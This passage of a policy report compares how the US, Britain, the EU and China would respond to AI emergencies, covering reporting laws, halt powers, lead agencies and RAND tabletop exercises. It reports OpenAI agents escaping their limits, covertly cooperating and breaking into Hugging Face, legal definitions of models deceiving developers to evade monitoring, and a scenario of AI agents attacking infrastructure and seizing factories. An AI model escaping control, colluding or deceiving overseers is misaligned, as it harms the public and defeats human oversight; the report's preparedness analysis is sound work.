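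NIST was still working on the definition in May 2026. At a workshop that month, its staff presented *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space" that proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing its weights. In an "AI-induced" incident, misuse or malfunction of the AI causes harm. NIST planned to start work on guidance for both, and its staff asked the audience whether existing guidance was already sufficient. That is slow progress for ten months. Loss of control would presumably belong in the second category, but none of the slides' examples involved a system escaping its limits. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped theirs.

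In May 2026 a contractor exposed some of CISA's passwords and access keys on a public website, and a journalist had to alert the agency. According to The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks*, CISA later admitted that it had no playbook ready and that staff spent time writing one early in the incident. It now advises other organisations to prepare playbooks for everything they expect to need.

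The information-sharing centre was not running by November 2025 either, and its legal basis was uncertain. Companies that share details of a cyberattack worry that the information will end up in court or with a regulator. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from this, but Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025. The law later came back into force, but Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, noted in November that it would expire again in December. The White House's AI task force discussed the same problem that week, and its members wanted infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

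President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. The clearinghouse, which is similar to the planned centre, would coordinate the search for software flaws, check which ones are real and help distribute the fixes. It could prevent many AI-enabled attacks, but it would do little to help officials respond to one already under way.

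The Action Plan's incident measures also leave a gap in investigating what went wrong after an emergency. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this for cybersecurity incidents until the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The board had completed only three major investigations and could not compel companies to hand over evidence. Even so, its report on a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud services publicly blamed the company for a string of avoidable errors, after Microsoft had misidentified the cause. Egan and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to demand documents. They argue that without one, investigators may not notice that AI was involved in an incident.

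### Plans for hackers and plans for disasters

The closest thing to a federal response plan for AI is the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan. CISA circulated a draft revision in December 2024. The plan divides the response to a serious cyber incident among several agencies to avoid duplicating work. Other agencies would deal with the wider consequences or supply technical knowledge. The last column below is an estimate of how each agency could help if an AI system escaped.

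| Agency | Usual task | Possible help with an escaped AI system |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate the attack and pursue whoever is behind it | Trace copies and get search warrants |
| CISA | Help victims protect and restore their networks | Warn other possible targets and help them block the system |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Collect and share intelligence | Find out whether a foreign state has a copy |
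| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models under agreements with developers | Identify the model and explain what it can do |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Coordinate federal disaster relief | Send generators and supplies if services fail |

The cyber plan would have been useful in the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents attacked another company's network. But the FBI's part of the plan assumes there is a culprit, and there may not be one if a model escapes. FEMA's help doesn't depend on finding a culprit. The president can declare an emergency whenever states need federal help to save lives or protect property, whatever the cause, so FEMA could respond to a blackout without knowing that AI was behind it.

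The federal government therefore has a plan for cyberattacks and a system for disaster relief, but neither assigns anyone the job of finding and containing a dangerous AI system. The Future Society says that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The June order comes close to creating such a threshold. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decide when a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". But this designation triggers no emergency response. The developer may offer the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and that section of the order cannot be used to create mandatory licensing.

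### Who would take charge

Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks across the federal government. The centre sits within NIST and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is the government's main source of technical knowledge about frontier models and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Egan and colleagues estimated that the centre needed about 100 staff, at a cost of $34.2 million, a small sum compared with the hundreds of billions that companies are investing in AI.

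The White House has since put other agencies ahead of the Commerce Department. Under the June order, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) design the tests of cyber abilities and only have to consult Commerce. The NSA is a natural choice for judging whether a model is good at hacking, but it has less obvious expertise in biological weapons or in models that deceive their developers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish the resulting framework, so outsiders cannot judge how the arrangement works.

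In October 2026 President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

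This partly addresses Wasil and colleagues' fear that news of a dangerous model would get stuck with a junior official, because Clayton can take it straight to the president. But all four leaders have other full-time jobs, and much of their work so far concerns policy. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window to decide how the government should handle AI. If the schedule holds, the window closes in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group would commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

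The task force is also building a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will design it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are ways around a model's safeguards. With such a system, officials could have learned about the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 before they resorted to export controls. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

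*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA is missing from the task force, although it would help the victims of an AI-enabled attack. The administration has also proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by roughly $707 million, or about 30%. But the June order gave CISA more work, including new directives to protect civilian government networks, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make it responsible for shutdown orders. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in November to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

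Clayton's group is the best candidate on paper to coordinate a response, but the FBI or CISA would probably do most of the work. Nobody has publicly settled which of them would lead if an AI system escaped on its own.

### The White House Accord

The administration's main agreement with the industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, after meeting the task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

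- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These steps would help mainly with prevention. An internal team might notice a misbehaving model sooner, and an auditor might find that a company's off switch doesn't work. But the companies write the standards themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors will also start a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing.

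None of the dated commitments covers what a company would do during an emergency, such as whom it would call, how quickly, or whether it would switch off a model at the government's request. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they run two of the largest cloud services and an escaped model could easily end up on their machines.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That might make companies take the accord more seriously, but it also supports the sceptics' complaint that officials already have a powerful means of pressuring companies and few rules about when to use it.

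### Reports to California and New York

California has gone further by passing a law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), it requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

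The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

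A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. A large developer, which under the law has more than $500 million in annual revenue, can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, a small amount for a company of that size.

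The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. It keeps them out of public records, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary every year. Members of the public can submit reports too. SB 53 does not let the office order a company to do anything about an incident.

The definitions also miss a lot. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. It might count as deception, since Hiscott and colleagues described covert cooperation among OpenAI's agents before the attack. OpenAI could reply that the agents were undergoing an evaluation, and whether the incident counted would then depend on what that evaluation was designed to test. This gap probably explains why Newsom asked his agencies in September for ways to make companies report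 more kinds of loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department normally supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how to inspect companies, but it has less experience of managing emergencies than California's disaster agency.

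On 10 August 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the state's Office of Emergency Services. The centre will use AI to find weaknesses in networks, strengthen them and respond to incidents. Every state agency will have an AI cybersecurity officer, and local governments and infrastructure operators will get better access to AI-enabled defences.

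Local governments may need the help. According to the California Governor's Office, a suspected Iran-linked operation had recently targeted more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. In late 2025 the federal government stopped funding a centre that had given states, cities and tribes free round-the-clock monitoring for more than two decades. The centre is moving to paid services, which small towns may struggle to afford. Governor Newsom, a prominent critic of the Trump administration, has a reason to stress its cuts, but the concern about small towns is fair.

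### Whether a report leads to a response

The earlier invented case, in which a cloud provider finds an unreleased model on its machines, illustrates The Future Society's warning that "reporting is not response." SB 53 puts no duty on the provider, because it covers only developers. The developer probably would not have to report on the first night either, since the stolen or escaped model has not injured anyone. If the developer called the Office of Emergency Services anyway, the office could alert the federal government, and the FBI and CISA could start work under the cyber plan. But the state could not force a second cloud company to search its machines that night, and the cyber plan gives no one the power to do so.

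The warning therefore holds, and the problem starts earlier than The Future Society suggests, because a report may not arrive until someone is hurt. The warning is weaker for emergencies that pose an immediate threat to life, because the 24-hour rule sends those reports to people who can act on them. In California, the office that receives the other reports also houses the state's cyber defenders.

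Reports may be more useful in the long run, because California's annual summaries could begin to build a record of past AI incidents, which planners lack and need to estimate how likely future ones are. SB 53 leaves out most near misses, though including them would make the record much better. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and can show where the next disaster might come from.

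## What Britain, the European Union and China have put in place

Britain, the European Union and China each have something that the United States lacks. The British government has moved its AI testing body into the prime minister's office, the EU has the legal power to take a dangerous model off the market, and China's national emergency plan mentions AI by name. Britain has tried to fit AI into its long-established system for civil emergencies, the EU treats AI mainly as a product that has to be safe to sell, and China does some of both.

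### How Britain classifies AI

The UK Government published the latest edition of its risk register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The government still treats AI as a chronic risk. It covers chronic risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis*, which groups 26 of them under seven themes. The AI chapter is under technology and cyber security, alongside chapters on the country's growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

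There is a reasonable case for not giving AI its own entry in the register. An AI emergency would probably reach the public as a cyberattack, a power cut or an outbreak of disease. The register already covers all of these, so a separate entry might only duplicate them. The 2026 edition also added several risks through which an AI emergency could arise. According to the UK government, they include a cyberattack on data infrastructure, a cyberattack on water systems and a "digital resilience failure", an entry that draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024.

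But a chronic risk is supposed to build up over many years, and ministers have described AI differently. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

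### Checking 23 capabilities

The British government's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, takes an "all hazards" approach, meaning it aims to improve the response to emergencies in general. That is closer to the view of Mengesha and colleagues than to the view of those who want AI-specific plans.

A year later, the Cabinet Office (2026) reported on progress in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*. Officials had assessed 23 response capabilities in the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal check of how ready the government is for its reasonable worst-case planning scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team was responsible for challenging the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The government has not published the findings but says it is addressing the "systemic" ones.

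The check is serious work, but it probably cannot find the gaps that matter most for AI. It reveals a missing capability when a worst-case scenario requires one that nobody has. As a chronic risk, AI has no worst-case scenario of its own, so officials have little reason to ask whether Britain could find and isolate a model that had copied itself across several data centres. The local version has the same problem. The Cabinet Office has assessed local responders on evacuation, animal disease, fuel shortages, cyber incidents, flooding and several other subjects, none of them specific to AI.

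Mengesha and colleagues think this would be easy to fix, because the government already does the difficult part, matching scenarios to capabilities at national scale, and would only need to add a broad enough set of AI scenarios. It could start from the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds at the end of the decade. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own crisis scenarios with those worlds and found that each fitted at least two. The scenarios fitted the fast-moving "Take-off" world better than "Slow Burn", so an official who expects slow progress may find them less persuasive.

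The five worlds are also of limited use to an emergency planner, because the exercise explores possible futures but not what a department would have to do in them. Britain's AI scenarios therefore do not specify the capabilities needed to respond. Britain does have a list of capabilities, but officials check it against scenarios in which AI plays at most a supporting part.

The government will soon have a chance to connect the two. It is reviewing the method behind its national risk assessment, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the results from 2027. It is also setting up independent panels to examine how ready it is for crises that would affect the whole country at once. It would not need a new law to ask one of those panels to look at a loss of control.

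### Who would take charge in Britain

In Britain, the department that handles a subject day to day also leads when something goes wrong, because it has the expertise, contacts and legal powers. For AI, that was clearly the science ministry until July 2026, when Burnham's new government broke it up. According to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*, responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The science ministry had also kept the separate AI risk register that Jarvis had pointed to in February, and it is unclear who maintains it now.

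No regulator is the obvious lead either. Many regulators deal with some kind of AI harm, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "no single body" coordinates them.

In practice the centre of government would probably take over. The COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, began work in 2025 and brought together the officials who work on long-term resilience and those who run the immediate response. In the year to June 2026 the government used its crisis structures for three storms, a summer of heatwaves, two terrorist attacks and the evacuation of British nationals during a hantavirus outbreak. None of these emergencies required officials to negotiate with a foreign software company over a system they could not inspect.

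The AI Security Institute would have to supply the technical knowledge. It has an international reputation for testing models. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach.

The institute can at least warn the prime minister quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to him that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, while stressing how uncertain this was. Burnham read passages to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to publish the letter that afternoon. In an emergency the institute could presumably reach him within hours, provided that the developer had given it access to the model.

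On 30 November Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee's job is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing the technology safely, so ministers will have to divide their attention between emergencies and economic growth. But with the prime minister in the chair, the committee can settle arguments between departments. A good early use of it would be to decide who would lead the response if a model escaped.

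### Reporting and emergency powers in Britain

No British law requires AI developers to report incidents. The closest thing is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament. It would require organisations such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers. The bill does not yet cover government services. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham thinks AI tools enabled, the government promised an amendment that would commit it only to reviewing whether the bill should cover them.

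The British bill and California's SB 53 place the duty to report on different parties. In the earlier invented case, the British bill might require a data centre that found a strange model on its machines to report it, if the intrusion counted as a serious attack, but would not require a report from the developer who had lost the model. SB 53 would require the developer to report, but not the data centre. Officials need both reports, because the data centre knows where the model is and the developer knows what it can do.

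Ministers also have no specific power to halt an AI system, and the Cabinet Office rejected a "kill switch" on 11 September. But twelve days later Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee has since recommended a power to restrict or halt deployment.

In an extreme case, ministers could fall back on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 of the Act lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy supplies, communications or health services. The regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property, so they could probably reach an AI system in a British data centre. The Act sets several conditions:

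- The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen.
- The need for new rules must be urgent.
- Existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with it.
- Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days in any case.

These are close to the limits that sceptics of emergency powers ask for, but they would slow the response. Officials would have to draft the regulations during the emergency, and government lawyers would have to agree that a misbehaving AI system met the 2004 legal definition of an emergency. Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

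The Cabinet Office has asked for views on a review of the Act. It is also reviving the "War Books", Cold War manuals that set out who would do what as a war approached. If officials drafted regulations for an AI emergency now and kept them ready in the same way, they could solve much of the speed problem without giving ministers new powers.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is already law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that provide these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

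The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns that phrase into deadlines. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare it with Chinese and American rules. They explain that the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. A signatory that learns its model was involved in an incident has:

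- two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which model weights leave the company's control;
- ten days to report a death;
- 15 days to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should give a company's lawyers less reason to delay it.

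These rules would cover more incidents than California's. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights only if somebody dies or is hurt, while the Code treats the theft itself as a serious incident. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have triggered the five-day rule, but the five days start only when the company finds out, which took OpenAI several days. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model the company has not yet put on the European market.

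Even a report made within two days would come too late to help contain an incident. Hospital managers in a blackout would know about it long before the AI Office did, so the report would mainly help investigators, other governments and the next potential victim. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers, data centres and operators of essential services to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Together, the two sets of rules place duties on both the developer and the owner of the machines, which neither Britain nor California does.

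The Code also contains an unusual form of early warning. Each company must define levels of risk for its models, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when it might develop a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. The authorities can then plan for that model before it exists. The companies have an interest in playing down the risk, but a rough date for when a dangerous ability might arrive could still help planners who can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

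Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run infrastructure. It is uncertain whether this duty has started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

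Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty may already be in force. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk appear to have been postponed, and until they apply it is unclear whom Article 73 binds. Companies will therefore probably not start reporting under it until December 2027. The postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

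### Taking a model off the European market

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Recalling software effectively means disabling it for existing customers. Among the British, American and European measures, this is the only such power that is aimed at AI models and already law.

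This is a regulator's power, though, and using it takes time. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must hear the company's side first. A company with €20 billion in sales could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, roughly what it would pay under the AI Kill Switch Act for defying an order for a month. The company's board would take that threat seriously, but it would not get a model switched off immediately if the company thought the Commission was wrong.

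The Act is also vague about when the Commission may ask for a recall. The main test is whether the request is "necessary and appropriate", which gives officials far more discretion than Sobel's three conditions would give a British minister. But officials can act before a disaster, and the warning does not have to come from the company. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

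The AI Office has clear authority over a model's developer but no police or engineers of its own. If an escaped model were running on rented machines in Finland and Germany, the office could press the developer for information, but Finnish and German authorities would have to search the machines and keep hospitals running. The EU leaves the emergency response to its 27 member states, which remain responsible for their own national security and have no common plan for an AI emergency.

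### China's emergency plan

China has gone furthest in naming AI as a possible national emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

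Zhang and colleagues conclude from the list that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but the list concerns monitoring, and "artificial intelligence security" could mean a wave of fake videos as easily as an escaped model. Another official text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, supports their reading better. The standards committee TC260 updated this non-binding guidance in 2025 and added preventing loss of control to its principles. The framework also covers the use of AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

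China has added AI to an emergency system that is about two decades old. The Chinese call it "One Plan, Three Systems", meaning emergency plans and the institutions, procedures and laws that support them. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into the usual four phases, from prevention to recovery, which officials have used for natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics.

In September 2025, TC260 applied the same four phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare in advance, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their response afterwards.

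This is the closest any of the three systems has come to an official AI response plan, but it is a recommendation about what companies should do. If a company could not control its AI system, the officials who had to contain it would have to rely on the general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues accept that much technical work remains. They propose requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures at set thresholds, which would strengthen the first two phases. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The comparison is fair, but a city needs both, and emergency response, the equivalent of fire escapes, is the less developed part of China's AI policy.

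### Reporting and powers in China

Most of China's binding AI rules grew out of worries about what chatbots tell the public. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, companies must register AI services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values". A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly concerning content, discrimination, fair dealing and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these measures mainly target such harms rather than catastrophes.

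The rules could still help in an emergency. Registration gives the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, a list of companies it might need to contact. The authorities also have a more direct way to shut down a chatbot than any British minister or American official has. Under the Interim Measures, they can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and the Emergency Response Law lets governments stop business activities that might make an emergency worse.

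Reporting deadlines are also much shorter. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration issued in September 2025 require most network operators to report a cybersecurity incident above the lowest level of severity within four hours. If an AI emergency began as a cyberattack, Chinese regulators might learn of it within hours. However, a Chinese company has little prospect of persuading a court to overrule the state on national security, a drawback that sceptics of emergency powers would recognise.

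China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to models that laboratories are still testing, even though a loss of control could begin at that stage. Voluntary commitments fill part of this gap. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models throughout development, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025.

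In the same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. If a model crosses a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, this can lead the developer to restrict further work or release.

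Such lines could trigger a government response, but only if officials learn that a model has crossed one. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not made the results public.

China has not publicly designated a lead agency for AI emergencies. The Cyberspace Administration is the most likely candidate because it already regulates AI companies. However, China's emergency system assigns incidents mainly by place and severity. Local governments handle the smaller ones, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes over the largest. This arrangement suits floods, but a model running quietly in four provinces might look like a minor local incident in each of them.

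The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | No published AI plan; general preparations for all hazards | No common plan for AI emergencies; companies write their own safety frameworks | National plan lists AI security; recommended four-phase guidelines for companies |
| **Lead** | Not publicly settled; COBR Directorate would probably coordinate, with advice from the AI Security Institute | AI Office for dealing with developers; member states for the emergency itself | Not publicly settled; probably the Cyberspace Administration or, for the largest incidents, the State Council |
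| **Reporting** | Voluntary for AI developers; 24 hours for serious cyberattacks in a bill | Required by law for models with systemic risk; deadlines of two to 15 days in a voluntary code | Required by law for cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours |
| **Power to halt** | None specific to AI; temporary regulations under the 2004 Act | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Authorities can order public AI services to suspend operation |

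## What exercises and real incidents have shown

No government has had to respond to an AI emergency, so nobody knows how well these arrangements would work in one. The evidence so far comes from exercises simulating AI crises, which officials and experts have held since at least 2024, and from the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. The break-ins did too little damage to count as emergencies, but they showed how long news of a misbehaving AI system takes to reach a government and how officials respond.

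### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The best-documented exercises come from RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND expects American AI policy to develop mainly through crises, so it runs the exercises to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

Each is a two-hour tabletop exercise for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs by October 2025. Each run used one of nine scenarios, and together they totaled more than 1,400 player hours.

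The loss-of-control scenario is called Robot Insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs that began in spring 2025. The crisis unfolds in two turns:

1. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. In Los Angeles 26 people die, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide how to respond anyway and how to prevent the next attack.
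2. A week later, investigators establish that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want. The players reconsider their first decisions and advise the president again.

The players cared most about attribution, which means working out who was behind the attack. Their preferred response depended almost entirely on the answer:

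- If China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI system had done it on its own, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks.

A president cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is close to the "no-regret" rule of Mengesha and colleagues. But a government would regret isolating a data centre if a hospital depended on it and the attacker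 had never entered it.

In all four runs, the players wanted to switch off vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were in use, which were most at risk, or how switching them off would affect the economy. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but sectors such as energy and health care are too broad to identify which machines to switch off.

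The second turn was harder. The players wanted to attack the AI agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a back channel to China that diplomats would set up beforehand. One group pointed out that agents this widespread had probably got into the telephone and internet networks that officials would need for the response. Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

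These are not necessarily the views of officials, because 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, 15 of them junior. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none had been a senior government decision-maker. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of current and former government people. Still, the findings about attribution and shutdown came up in every run, including that one, so the mix of players probably does not explain them.

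*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes a biological crisis in the same series. The players proposed monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence work. Both sets of players wanted to understand the danger sooner, but hardly any of the other biological proposals would help a government switch off hijacked robots.

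### Exercises that governments ran

The American government began with narrower scenarios. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the first federal tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 people from agencies and companies met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, dealt with an incident affecting the financial sector. In both, the players had to decide what information to share, with whom and when.

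CISA used the results in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which sets out what companies could report and what the agency would do with the information. OpenAI contributed to it. The playbook is voluntary and mostly covers cases where outsiders attack an AI system or use one. But CISA was right to focus on information sharing, because who told whom, and when, largely determined how the incidents of 2026 unfolded.

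In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a broader, full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants considered several ways AI might develop and what each would mean for national and global security. The main recommendation is that governments immediately assess and address the most difficult scenarios, since these are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon. CIGI calls its findings preliminary. Such an exercise can persuade senior officials that the subject deserves their time, but it does not give them practice in responding to an incident.

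Governments often keep the results of security exercises to themselves. Officials in several countries may therefore have practised more than the public record suggests.

### What a rehearsal can show

Tabletop exercises are good at revealing what nobody knows. A plan may include the instruction "shut down affected systems", but an official who has to tell a facilitator which systems, through which company and by what time soon discovers that there is no list. Exercises also reveal conflicting expectations, such as the disagreement over what civilians should do.

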